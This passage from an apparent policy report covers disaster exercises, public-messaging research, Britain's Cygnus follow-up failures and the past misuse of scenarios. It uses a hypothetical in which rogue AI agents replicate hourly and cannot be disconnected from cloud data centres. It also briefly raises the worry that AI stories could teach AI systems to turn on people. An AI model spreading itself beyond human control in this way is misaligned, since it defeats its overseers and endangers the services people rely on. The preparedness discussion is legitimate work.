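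If the half-day exercise described earlier shows that no official can order the cloud company to disconnect the rogue agents, the organisers could draft two remedies straight away. One would be a voluntary agreement that a minister and the main cloud companies could sign within a month, stating whom to call and what the companies will do. The other would be a clause for a bill that lets the minister order a disconnection, with compensation for customers and a fallback for hospitals. Both drafts should go to the companies and hospitals early, because their objections will be easier to deal with then than after a disaster.

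Someone also has to be available to explain the findings at short notice, as Larsen was. A short recording of the exercise is worth keeping for the same reason. Cheney had not attended Dark Winter, but his chief of staff could use the recording to show him what had happened.

When an incident brings attention, as those of 2026 did for AI, the organisers should publish their assumptions again before repeating their conclusions. One page is enough to give the figure used for each important assumption, the reason for choosing it, the range that critics would accept, and which recommendations hold across that range. Suppose an exercise assumed that rogue AI agents double in number every hour. One agent would become nearly 17 million in a day. If the number doubled once a day instead, one agent would become 128 in a week. The government lacks the power to disconnect them in either case, but only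 the faster rate supports demanding that it be able to do so within an hour.

The same page should describe how the real incident differs from the imagined one and what new evidence would justify a larger response. A university health system took this approach to smallpox in 2003. It decided not to vaccinate its staff immediately, but it planned how to do so and named the events that would make it start: a case anywhere in the world, a government warning of serious risk, or the discovery of the virus outside the two official laboratories.

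## Telling the public, and what surveys and experiments found

Most people will encounter an AI catastrophe scenario in a film, headline or short video, rather than in a report that states its assumptions. Those who publicise such scenarios usually hope that a frightened audience will press politicians to act. Surveys found that people who watched *The Day After* worried more about nuclear war but changed their views on policy almost not at all. Researchers have since tested many other frightening messages, including a Hollywood film about climate change, which they studied in several countries.

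### What *The Day After Tomorrow* did to its audience

In *The Day After Tomorrow*, which opened in May 2004, global warming shuts down an Atlantic current and brings on a new ice age within days. For *Double Impact* (2004), Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz questioned filmgoers in six German cities before and after they saw the film. Lowe, Brown and colleagues did the same in Norwich, England, for *Does tomorrow ever come?* (2006). In the United States, Anthony Leiserowitz used national surveys to compare viewers with non-viewers in *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004). PIPA also asked about the film in a separate American poll, *Eight in 10 Americans Support McCain-Lieberman Climate Change Legislation* (2004).

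| Study | Sample | Soon after the film | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* | Two national surveys, with extra viewers in the second | 83% of viewers concerned about global warming, against 72% of non-viewers | No result given |
| PIPA | 753 Americans | No significant effect on attitudes | Not studied |
| Lowe and colleagues | 301 viewers | Average concern up from 4.20 to 4.39 out of 5 | Urgency had faded after a month, according to 11 viewers |
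| Reusswig and colleagues | 1,118 viewers | Share calling climate change "very probable" down from 41.8% to 25.7% | Most of the fall remained after four weeks, among 101 viewers |

In *The Day After Tomorrow*, a later account of his study, Leiserowitz concludes that a film can have social impact "at scale". But by his own figures, about 10% of Americans saw the film in cinemas, so even if it caused the whole 11-point difference, it raised concern across the country by only about one point. The film may not have caused all of the difference, because people who already cared about the climate had more reason to buy a ticket. Leiserowitz adjusted for demographic and political differences, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

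But the PIPA poll is weak evidence against him. If a tenth of its respondents had seen the film, the poll compared about 75 viewers with about 680 others. With so few viewers, it could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

The British and German studies followed the same people over time, which avoids comparing filmgoers with everyone else. But neither had a control group to separate the film's effect from that of the publicity around it. In Norwich, concern rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary around the average. Viewers also became more worried about radioactive waste and the loss of species, which the film is not about.

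After seeing the film, viewers in both countries became less sure that the danger was real or near. Norwich viewers thought it less likely that they would experience climate change in their lifetimes. In Germany, most of those who changed their minds moved from "very probable" to "rather probable", and the share choosing either answer fell only from 91% to 89%. Reusswig and colleagues suggest that people had expected slow warming, saw sudden freezing, and came out doubting what they thought they knew. *Hollywood and Climate Change* (2004), a blog post on another British study, reports that viewers wanted to spend more of an imaginary $1,000 on cutting emissions but understood the science less well.

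A film in which an AI system seizes every computer on Earth in an afternoon could have the same effect on people who had begun to worry about a slower loss of control. The German results are also somewhat encouraging, because viewers' willingness to act did not fall along with the perceived probability, and they put more of the responsibility on governments and companies. Reusswig and colleagues count that shift as a possible drawback because they also wanted individuals to change their habits, though someone campaigning for a law would welcome it.

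### How long the concern lasts

Two of the 11 Norwich viewers who discussed the film a month later had wanted to do something but had not known what. One complained that "it kind of finished without telling you what you could actually do". Others had gone back to their daily lives.

Howell (2011), in *Lights, camera … action?*, notes that none of five studies of *The Day After Tomorrow* checked whether viewers took any action. She therefore surveyed 241 people at an Edinburgh cinema who saw *The Age of Stupid*, a 2009 film that mixes documentary with scenes set in a ruined world in 2055. Immediately afterwards, they felt more motivated and more able to do something about climate change. Among the 162 who answered again 10 to 14 weeks later, those gains had disappeared.

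Some viewers had nevertheless changed their behaviour. This is more promising than the fading attitudes suggest, since people who act in the first week don't need to still be alarmed in the twelfth. But the actions were self-reported, and the audience was far from typical. Before the film, 82% were already "very concerned" and more than a third were active in a group that campaigned on climate change. Bumpus and Auffray (2024), in *How To Get Cli-Fi To Hit the Mark*, reviewed the research on climate films and found very little evidence that they change behaviour.

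### Whether fear works better with a remedy

Health researchers have run far more experiments on fear than film researchers have. Typically, one group gets a frightening message about smoking or a disease and another gets a milder message or none. The researchers then divide the difference between the groups' average answers or behaviour by the standard deviation, which gives a figure called *d*.

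The largest meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, covered 248 samples and more than 27,000 people. It found an average *d* of 0.29 for attitudes, intentions and behaviour together, which means the average person who got the more frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was larger when the message told people what they could do, and when it asked for a single action instead of a lasting habit. One of the researchers, Dolores Albarracín, still advised against relying on fear alone, saying in Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015) that teaching people the skills they need would usually work better.

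*Threatening communication* applied a stricter standard, including only experiments that varied the threat and the remedy separately and then measured what people did. Only six qualified. In these, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when people also had good reason to think they could deal with it (*d* = 0.31), and information about the remedy changed behaviour only when the threat was high (*d* = 0.71). Six experiments are too few to settle the sizes of these effects, but the pattern fits the complaints from Norwich.

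Researchers disagree about what happens when a frightening message offers no remedy. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) found that fear can also make people defensive, so they avoid the subject or reject the message. The larger analysis found no conditions in which frightening messages backfired. In a more recent analysis, assuring people that they could act made no measurable difference to the results, which complicates the advice to add a remedy.

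These health experiments probably overstate how well a campaign about AI would work. A smoker who quits benefits even if nobody else quits. A person frightened by a story about rogue AI can write to a legislator, but the letter only matters if many others write too and the legislator has something to vote for. The nearest equivalent to the single action in the health experiments is a request to support one named bill.

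### Killer robots

Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, are a closer comparison. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots" and borrow images from science fiction. In an article for Good Authority, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter describe an experiment on whether science fiction films influence opinion about the real weapons. They asked Americans which films they had seen, and reminded some respondents of popular culture before asking about autonomous weapons.

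People who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to the weapons. This is only a correlation, because viewers choose their own films. The experiment did randomise who received the reminder, which strengthened opposition among the heaviest consumers of science fiction. A campaign that mentions *The Terminator* may therefore strengthen opposition among people who already know such stories well, but the experiment did not test whether showing the film to someone unfamiliar with them would change their mind.

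The frightening name "killer robots" seems to have had less effect than its critics feared. Carpenter reported in an earlier blog post that support for a ban campaign was the same whether the question said "killer robots" or "fully autonomous weapons". The name did seem to attract journalists.

### Experiments on messages about AI

People who work on AI's present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, have often complained that talk of extinction distracts from those harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, about its present harms or about its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present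 harms, which remained their greater concern.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the result as proof that the complaint is false. The result is good evidence about what readers think, but the experiments did not test whether the two concerns compete for policymakers' time. A parliamentary committee with limited time may have to choose between them, even if its members worry about both.

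Warnings about present harms may still mobilise people better than warnings of extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce a lasting movement because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger to their own lives. They found that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. The team includes professional campaigners, who have practical experience of what works but also a stake in the answer. A campaign that follows their advice might win a law that does nothing to prevent loss of control, because voters worried about jobs may be satisfied with retraining grants.

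The 89 participants in the Harvard survey mentioned earlier heard a short talk by Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and then a longer conversation in which the host raised objections. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would wipe out or permanently disempower humanity, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, though most participants did not change their estimates.

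| Familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* had no control group and measured opinion only on the evening of the event. Soares is also one of its two authors. The newcomers' opinions shifted enough to take seriously, but the result for experts is based on two people. Common sense and the results for the climate films suggest that some of the change had faded by the summer.

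A better test would show 1,000 randomly chosen people a short film about an AI catastrophe, another 1,000 the same film with a named bill at the end, and a third group of 1,000 an unrelated film. The researchers would ask about AI policy that day and again after three months, and count how many people in each group emailed their representative. If 3% did so after the first film and 6% after the second, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

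### When the date passes

People remember the date in a publicized scenario, and they may trust the next warning less if nothing happens by then. Evidence for this "cry wolf" effect comes mainly from weather warnings. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed more people in areas where recent warnings had more often been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the local share of false alarms raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%.

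A false alarm does not always discourage people from evacuating the next time. In 1996 officials in South Carolina ordered coastal residents to evacuate before Hurricane Bertha and again, two months later, before Hurricane Fran, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. The geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed residents afterwards and found that the first false alarm had little influence on who left the second time. Residents made their own decisions using several sources, especially forecasts of the storm's path.

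In 2015, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, psychologists at the University of Washington, asked volunteers to decide each night whether to pay for salting a town's roads, with advice from a computer. The volunteers trusted the advice less when it gave more false alarms. Telling them the probability of freezing improved their decisions more than modestly reducing the number of false alarms did.

Unlike tornado warnings, catastrophe scenarios reach people rarely and are not followed by a siren. These differences matter, but the experiment still supports putting a probability beside any date. If the events in *AI 2027* have not happened by January 2028, its title will make it look like a failed prediction to many people. A communicator can reduce the damage by saying beforehand what would count as a miss, and by announcing a miss before critics do.

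### When an exercise looks like a plot

Scenarios can also cause problems when similar events soon follow. On 18 October 2019, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation held Event 201, a tabletop exercise in New York about a new coronavirus. In the scenario, the virus spread from pigs to people in Brazil and killed 65 million people in 18 months. The organisers broadcast the exercise live and put the recordings online.

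Within three months a real coronavirus was spreading from Wuhan, and people were sharing clips of the exercise as evidence that its sponsors had predicted the pandemic or planned it. On 24 January 2020 the Johns Hopkins centre said in a statement that the scenario was fictional and that its death toll was not a forecast for the new virus. The rumours continued, and one of the exercise's recommendations made them worse. It had called on media companies to suppress false messages, so believers could present any later removal of their videos as part of the plan.

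It is hard to say how much the exercise added to these beliefs. In a June 2020 Pew Research Center survey, a quarter of American adults thought it was definitely or probably true that powerful people had planned the outbreak. Many would probably have thought so without Event 201, since such theories accompany most epidemics, but the exercise gave believers footage, real names and a date.

In 2021 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, ran an exercise in which terrorists released an engineered monkeypox virus on 15 May 2022. The real outbreak of monkeypox, now called mpox, came to light in Britain that same month. The organisers had picked a plausible disease and an arbitrary date, but once again the match was close enough to look suspicious.

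Secrecy would be a poor answer, because a leaked exercise looks worse than a published one. Organisers can number the days instead of giving dates, and put the word "fictional" on every frame of a recording so that it appears in any clip. They can also explain why they chose the danger, as Event 201's designers easily could by pointing to SARS and MERS. For an AI exercise, the page of assumptions recommended earlier can record when the organisers wrote the scenario and what they knew at the time.

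### From opinion to a vote

Broad public support can last for years without producing a law. Two weeks after *The Day After Tomorrow* opened, 81% of Americans in the PIPA poll supported the targets in a Senate bill to limit greenhouse gases, and 67% still did when told it might cost the average household $15 a month. The Senate had rejected the bill by 55 votes to 43 the previous October. It rejected a revised version in June 2005 by 60 votes to 38.

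The poll helps explain how senators could do this safely. Only 31% of people thought global warming pressing enough to justify significant costs now, and 58% assumed that their own member of Congress would vote for the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that the Bush administration opposed. Treaty supporters who assumed this had little reason to complain.

Public opinion on AI may be similar. In a July 2023 YouGov poll, 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A film that raised that figure to 75% would achieve less than one that persuaded a small share of those who already agree to contact their representatives.

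That work has to start before the film is released. Leiserowitz and a colleague, Philip Solomon Hart, studied visits to six websites about global warming and found that interest rose from ten days before the release of *The Day After Tomorrow* until 19 days after it. Some organisations launched their pages on the day of release and missed the first week. For a film about AI, the page should be ready two weeks before release, with the name of one bill, each legislator's position on it and a way to send a message. A caption at the end of the film can separate what has happened from what the writers invented and give the page's address. Within a month, the campaign should write again to everyone who signed up, while they still remember why.

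Even then, the number of people who act may be small. In Norwich, 2.7% of viewers said they would join an environmental group or lobby the government. If ten million Americans watched a film about AI, the same share would be 270,000 people. If one in ten of them wrote to Congress, each member of the House would receive about 60 letters.

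## Getting the findings acted on

After an exercise, its organisers usually write the after-action report and move on, leaving officials to hire staff, change the law or buy equipment. Exercise Cygnus, the British pandemic exercise of 2016, is the best-documented case of this follow-up failing, because the UK Covid-19 Inquiry later obtained the minutes, letters and progress tables. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the inquiry's first report, traces what happened to the findings over the three and a half years after the exercise.

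### What Cygnus simulated and found

Cygnus ran for three days in October 2016 and involved more than 950 people. They came from 13 government departments, the devolved nations, the health services of England and Wales, six prisons and eight local resilience forums, which are partnerships of local public services. The scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. Participants held four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's national crisis centre.

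The exercise produced 22 detailed lessons. Hospitals, social care and the services that handle the dead could not expand quickly enough. Organisations had planned separately, and people relied on memories of the 2009 swine flu outbreak instead of consulting the plans. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, which would need support to take them. The overall conclusion was that Britain's preparations were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

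Much of this was already known. Hallett lists 13 key exercises held between 2003 and 2018 and finds that the same weaknesses kept reappearing, including in testing, contact tracing, isolation, border controls, and spare capacity in hospitals and social care.

### How the work stalled

The findings reached the top of government. In February 2017 a ministerial sub-committee on emergencies discussed pandemic influenza, which Prime Minister Theresa May described as the greatest risk the country faced. Ministers agreed to consider asking people without essential jobs to stay at home, to plan for several kinds of pandemic, and to examine more radical ways of slowing transmission. But nobody at the meeting mentioned Cygnus's main conclusion.

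In March the government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, co-chaired by the Cabinet Office and the Department of Health. Its work plan covered social care, excess deaths, staff absence and draft emergency legislation, but left out all three ideas ministers had agreed to pursue in February.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2017 | The head of the government's emergency planning team warns that the programme lacks resources |
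| Early 2018 | The original deadline for finishing all the work passes |
| April 2018 | Two ministers write that "a lot has been achieved" and set out 12 more months of work |
| November 2018 | The board meets, then does not meet again for a year |
| January 2019 | The emergency planning team pauses all but a few essential activities to prepare for leaving the EU without a deal |
| 23 January 2020 | The board meets again, with Covid-19 already spreading in China |
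| June 2020 | 14 of the 22 lessons are still incomplete |

The last figure comes from a table dated June 2020, though it is sometimes quoted as the position before the pandemic. Officials had completed at most eight of the 22 lessons before 2020, unless they later reopened some. By January 2020 the board had a draft bill and had done some of the work on excess deaths. It had not finished planning how hospitals and social care would expand, or updated the national pandemic strategy, which dated from 2011.

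The sub-committee that had asked for the board did not meet again after February 2017, so ministers had no regular meeting where they could ask why the work was late. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the inquiry he had been reassured that "everything was in hand because there was a structure". Four months after he took office, the board stopped meeting for a year.

### Why officials did not finish

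Brexit, the usual explanation, added to the delay in a programme that was already in trouble. Operation Yellowhammer, the planning for a departure without a deal, took staff from pandemic work in all four nations of the UK. But the warning about resources came in August 2017, and ministers had extended the deadline by a year before the no-deal work grew sharply in the second half of 2018. Hallett concludes that the board would have missed its deadline even without Yellowhammer.

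Oliver Dowden and Michael Gove, both ministers at the time, argued that the no-deal preparations also helped. Dowden said they had made the country "match fit" for the pandemic, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could redeploy. The inquiry also heard that officials understood supply chains better and had larger stocks of critical medicines. These benefits were real, but they did not include a plan for care homes, and both men had an interest in defending the choice.

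A senior Cabinet Office official counted at least 32 emergencies since 2009 that had forced the department to change its priorities, or more than two a year. A follow-up plan that works only if nothing else goes wrong will therefore probably fail. Pausing some work in an emergency is reasonable, but someone should have to decide which work stops, when it resumes and who accepts the risk.

The Welsh board appears to have decided to do nothing until the UK board updated the 2011 strategy, but the UK board never updated it. Northern Ireland had no functioning executive from 2017 to 2020, and an internal email of November 2019 described the state of its civil contingencies team as "dire". Scotland's board also stopped meeting for months, but only eight of its 22 Cygnus recommendations were incomplete when the pandemic arrived. The comparison with the UK government is rough because the two governments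 may have judged completion differently.

Hallett also blames bureaucracy. Officials wrote long plans and guidance documents, which are easier to finish than a laboratory network or a reserve of care workers, and used jargon and euphemisms that hid which tasks were unfinished. A progress report could therefore list many completed documents even if hospitals had no more capacity than before.

Staff turnover made this worse. If a quarter of a team leaves each year, only about 42% of the people who attended an exercise will still be there three years later. The rest of the team will know about the exercise only if they can find the report and have a reason to read it.

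### Who did not see the report

Only eight of the 42 local resilience forums took part in Cygnus. The report's distribution list included all 42, and the government planned to put the report on ResilienceDirect, an online service for emergency planners. But the Local Government Association, which represents councils, did not learn the conclusions until 2020, when it obtained the report through a legal case brought by another organisation. The Royal College of Nursing and private care home providers were also unable to learn from the report or respond to it.

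This mattered because several of the findings concerned social care, which councils and private companies mostly provide. These providers could have told the government how many extra patients they could take and what it would cost. Councils could also have started preparing without waiting for the national board.

The association learned even later about Exercise Alice, which was held in February 2016 and imagined an outbreak of the coronavirus disease MERS. It found out only in the autumn of 2022, through the inquiry's work. Its chief executive, Mark Lloyd, said that knowing about issues such as the possible importance of quarantine "would have changed what we were doing in our local planning". That is easy to say afterwards, and councils were also short of money, but they had no opportunity to use the exercise in their planning.

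Publishing the findings would have let nurses, care providers and members of parliament ask about specific gaps while there was still time to close them, although the government could have ignored the report.

### What finishing the work would have achieved

Hallett writes that Britain would have been "far better prepared" for Covid-19 if it had acted on its past exercises and had a better system for running them. This is plausible for the exercises as a whole, but less so for Cygnus alone. Cygnus tested only influenza, and it began in the seventh week of its imagined pandemic, too late for players to stop or slow the first outbreaks. No exercise in any of the four nations had tested mass contact tracing, compulsory social distancing or a lockdown. Implementing all 22 lessons from Cygnus would have helped hospitals, care homes and mortuaries cope with large numbers of patients and deaths,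 but would not have given Britain a system for testing and tracing millions of people.

The Department of Health had separately started to study how East Asian countries used quarantine, but it put the project on hold while it reviewed its priorities. By 2020 officials had still not discussed how to isolate large numbers of people. Unlike South Korea's laboratory staff, the participants in Exercise Cygnus could not fix the problems on their own, because the remedies needed money and cooperation from organisations that had not taken part.

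An exercise can fail by leaving out the most important decision, and also by producing findings that nobody acts on. To reduce the first risk, organisers can ask outsiders to challenge the scenario before the exercise starts. Hallett recommends a "red team" of experts from outside government for this. Such a team might have asked what would happen if the virus was not influenza.

### The Inquiry's remedies and the government's answer

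Hallett made ten recommendations in July 2024, several of them about exercises. The official response, UK Government (2025), published in January 2025, "broadly agrees" with the recommendations but weakens some of the most specific promises. The July 2025 update, Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025), settled a question the January response had left open.

| | What the inquiry recommended | What the government said in January 2025 | Later position |
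|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic exercise | At least every three years | Regular exercises, with no fixed interval | One in autumn 2025; yearly national exercises on various risks planned for 2026–2030 |
| Findings | A public report within three months of every civil emergency exercise | Public reports on the largest national exercises only, which may take 12 months | Same position in July 2025 |
| Action plan | A public plan within six months, naming who will do what | Guidance recommends agreeing one within six months | A framework for managing lessons in preparation |
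| Archive | One online collection for the whole UK | Officials testing options | Still testing options in July 2025 |
| Independent body | Set up by law, with an interim version within a year | Undecided | Declined in July 2025; expert panels instead |

The government reasonably argued against promising a pandemic exercise every three years, because large exercises are expensive and it also has to test its plans for other disasters, such as a national power cut. But if it ran one large exercise a year and rotated through six risks, it would test each only every six years, by which time few of the original participants would still be in their posts. It could run smaller exercises in between, but it did not promise to publish their findings.

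The longer timetable for reports is harder to defend. Organisers know the most urgent findings within days, although collecting evidence from thousands of participants takes time. They could publish a short list of these findings within three months and a full evaluation later. The government's guidance already recommends circulating a report within three months of an exercise.

The inquiry wanted an independent body, established by law, to assess how well prepared the country was and recommend what it needed. The government agreed that it needed more outside scrutiny but said a new statutory body was unnecessary, pointing to the National Audit Office, parliament's Public Accounts Committee and its own expert groups. Instead, the UK Resilience Academy, a government training body, would convene panels chaired by people from outside government to examine the most serious risks in turn. The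 panels were to start work in April 2026, and the government promised to publish their conclusions and what it had done in response.

The panels may produce advice as good as a statutory body's, and neither could make a minister spend money. But a government that disliked the advice could stop convening the panels without asking parliament, whereas it would need to change the law to abolish a statutory body. The panels also take the risks in turn, so some risks will have to wait.

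By July 2025 the government had also marked as "closed" a recommendation that it report to parliament on its preparations at least every three years. It makes a statement every year, but the inquiry also wanted each report to compare the cost of accepting a risk with the cost of reducing it, and the government has not promised this in its responses to the recommendation. Those responsible for carrying out a recommendation should not be the only ones who can mark it as closed.

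### Exercise Pegasus

Exercise Pegasus, in autumn 2025, corrected two of the main faults in Cygnus. Its imaginary disease was a new enterovirus from a fictional island instead of influenza, and the exercise began when the disease emerged. A ministerial statement gave the three main days as 18 September for emergence, 9 October for containment and 30 October for mitigation (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Every government department, the devolved governments and local resilience forums took part (UK Government, *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*). The government calls Pegasus the largest pandemic exercise in British history.

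Officials used some of the findings before the evaluation was complete. The UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, published in 2026, draws on early lessons from Pegasus and replaces the 2011 strategy that the readiness board had failed to update. The government announced about £1 billion for health protection at the same time. It was already preparing the strategy before the exercise began, and the strategy also draws on Covid-19 itself, so Pegasus should not get all the credit. The exercise probably affected the strategy's content more than the decision to write one.

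The full findings have taken longer. In January 2026 Lord Harris, who chairs the National Preparedness Commission, asked about the exercise in the House of Lords. The minister replied that a final phase on recovery would be held that summer and a report would follow in winter (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A winter report would come more than a year after the last main day of the exercise, well past the three months the inquiry recommended, but within the government's own 12-month limit if counted from the recovery phase. A government can therefore postpone the report by adding phases to an exercise, without missing its 12-month deadline. Setting a separate reporting deadline for each phase would prevent this.

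The Cabinet Office also made its progress easier to follow by launching a public dashboard on the inquiry's recommendations in November 2025. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) notes that the dashboard was redesigned a year later. Outsiders can use a dashboard to check progress, provided that it records missed dates as well as completed tasks.

The House of Lords National Resilience Committee is not convinced that enough has changed. *Are we ready?* (2026) found dozens of committees, strategies and plans with "resilience" in their titles, most of them unconnected to one another, and found that most plans deal with one emergency at a time. In *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026), the committee calls for a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience. Such a minister would be harder to divert to another operation like Yellowhammer,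 but would still depend on other departments for most of the money and staff.

### A follow-up procedure for an AI exercise

The half-day exercise on rogue AI agents described earlier might show that ministers cannot order a cloud company to disconnect a data centre, that hospitals could not work without it, and that nobody has agreed who would lead the response. The organisers should turn each finding into a task while the people with the authority to accept it are still in the room.

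Every task needs one person who is responsible for it, even if two departments share the work. This owner should be identified by job title so that the responsibility passes to a successor. The owner must have the authority and budget to do the work, or a written promise of both from someone who has them. If the owner depends on another organisation, the register should show what the owner will do in the meantime. The Welsh board, for example, could have started assessing care homes while it waited for the UK strategy.

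The deadline should come with a test of whether the weakness still exists. "Produce guidance on hospital continuity" is a poor task because someone can finish it without helping any hospital.

| Finding | Owner | Deadline | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreed lead official | Head of the national security staff | 30 days | A duty officer called at 3 a.m. can name the lead and reach that person within 15 minutes |
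| Hospitals depend on one data centre | Health ministry's head of emergency planning | Six months | Two of the 40 hospitals work for a day using only backup records |
| No power to disconnect a cloud provider | Interior ministry's chief lawyer | Draft clause in three months; bill in parliament in 12 | An outside lawyer confirms that the new law covers the order used in the exercise |

The health ministry should estimate the cost of backup records before it accepts the deadline. If it cannot afford them for all 40 hospitals, it can start with those that have emergency departments, which is better than recording the whole finding as "in progress" for three years.

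Every three months, the government should publish whether each task is open, late, paused, rejected or done. The entry for a paused task should give a restart date and the name of the minister who agreed to the pause. The entry for a rejected task should give the reason, because a minister may legitimately decide that a remedy costs too much or gives the state too much power. An auditor, or an expert who did not organise the exercise, should check the evidence before anyone marks a task as done.

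Some details must stay secret, because a list of hospitals that fail without a particular data centre would be useful to an attacker. But the government can publish the owner, deadline and status, and give the details to a parliamentary committee in private. It should also send the findings directly to every organisation that would have to act, including those that did not take part. In this case that means hospitals, water companies and cloud providers.

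A research institute that runs its own exercise cannot order officials to act, but it can send each finding to the official responsible, ask for a reply within 60 days, and publish the replies with a list of those who did not answer. It can also ask a legislator to put a question to the minister, as Lord Harris did about Pegasus. A question such as "On what date will the government be able to disconnect a compromised data centre?" is harder to evade than one about whether ministers take AI risk seriously.

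The organisers should book the repeat exercise before the first one ends. A year later, new players would face the same three decisions with different details, such as a compromised system at a bank instead of a waterworks. If the players name a leader in five minutes but the hospitals still lose their records, the health ministry's task goes back to "open", even if the register showed it as closed the day before. Between exercises, the organisers can run smaller tests every month, such as calling a duty officer at 3 a.m., which takes little effort.

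## How scenarios have made policy worse

Officials who act on a scenario may still act badly. The smallpox programme that followed Dark Winter took staff away from other preparations for bioterrorism. Critics say other scenarios protected a dangerous industry or gave a terrorist group an idea. A newer worry is that stories about AI turning on people could teach AI systems to do so.

### A frightening estimate and a limit on liability

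In the mid-1950s the US government wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations, but the companies would not accept the risk of accident claims larger than insurers would cover. Senator Clinton Anderson and Representative Melvin Price proposed that the government pay claims above that level, up to $500 million. Their bill stalled in July 1956. That month Anderson asked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, how much damage a runaway reactor could do.

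*Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1997), an official history of nuclear regulation, describes a study of reactor accidents that researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory finished in March 1957. The study became known by its document number, WASH-740. The researchers imagined a reactor about 30 miles from a major city. In the worst of their three accidents, half of the reactor's radioactive products escape into the air. Depending largely on the weather, this kills between zero and 3,400 people, injures up to 43,000 and causes $500,000 to $7 billion in property damage.

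The researchers also asked experts how likely such an accident was. Some refused to guess, and the rest gave estimates from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year. For 100 reactors, that means a yearly chance between one in 1,000 and one in ten million. The researchers warned that these numbers had "no demonstrable basis in fact".

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. According to the Department of Energy (2021), the act was meant to guarantee compensation for victims and to cap the industry's liability so that nuclear power could grow. The $500 million the government committed under the act would have covered about 7% of the property damage in the worst case.

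WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, has published the charge that the AEC used WASH-740 to lobby for the Price-Anderson Act and rush it through. There is a documented link, since Anderson requested the study with the bill in mind, and AEC staff wanted it approved by 20 March so that it would reach Congress before hearings on the 25th. But the $500 million limit was already in the 1956 bill, which the insurance and nuclear industries had both endorsed. WASH-740 even gave opponents an argument against the limit, because it did not name a maximum for the damage. The study probably strengthened the case for some kind of government cover, but it did not produce the limit.

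Whether the act made policy worse is also disputed. Without it, victims of a large accident might have won claims against a company that could not pay them, but a company that can lose only a fixed sum has less reason to spend money on safety. Representative Chet Holifield asked in 1956 whether government cover would encourage companies to build reactors in less suitable places. Congress later dealt with part of the problem by extending the act in a form that, according to a White House memorandum in the Ford Library (1975), raised the limit on operators' liability and gradually moved the cover from the government to private sources.

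An estimate that one accident could bankrupt an industry can support stricter safety rules, remote sites or a ban, but it can equally support protecting the industry from bankruptcy. In 1957, only that protection had a bill already drafted. An author who estimates that a rogue AI system could do a trillion dollars of damage should expect developers to ask for similar protection. The author could publish the estimate with a list of conditions that any limit on liability should meet. For example, a developer might have to buy all the insurance available and pass an outside safety test, and the limit might expire after five years unless the legislature renewed it.

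### Telling an enemy where to look

Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's second-in-command, wrote to its military commander, Mohammed Atef, on 15 April 1999 that the group had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" about how easily people could make them (extract from a book by the journalist Peter Bergen, reproduced on the website 911plus). The same year, Zawahiri began a secret programme to develop such weapons, code-named Yogurt, according to History News Network's *Al Qaeda at the Office*. The letter was on one of two computers from al-Qaeda's Kabul office that the Wall Street Journal reporter Alan Cullison bought in Afghanistan in late 2001 (ArtsJournal, 2004).

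This evidence is rare because Zawahiri was writing privately and had no reason to mislead Americans. But he may have exaggerated to win Atef's support, and other evidence suggests al-Qaeda had its own motives. Harmouch (2026) attributes the group's weapons work to a longstanding ambition and notes that Osama bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a "Muslim religious duty". According to a Belfer Center report, Zawahiri later cancelled an attack on the New York subway in favour of "something better", which suggests that al-Qaeda's leaders judged weapons by their own goals. American warnings may have affected when Zawahiri became interested in biological weapons, but they did not create his wish to kill large numbers of people.

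The claim that caught Zawahiri's attention, that biological weapons were easy to make, was also misleading. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that government programmes and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo all found them difficult to produce and spread. Bain and Cirincione (2006) praise the biological weapons specialist Milton Leitenberg for challenging a "pervasive exaggeration" of the terrorist threat. Correcting that exaggeration would also have made the warnings less useful to Zawahiri.

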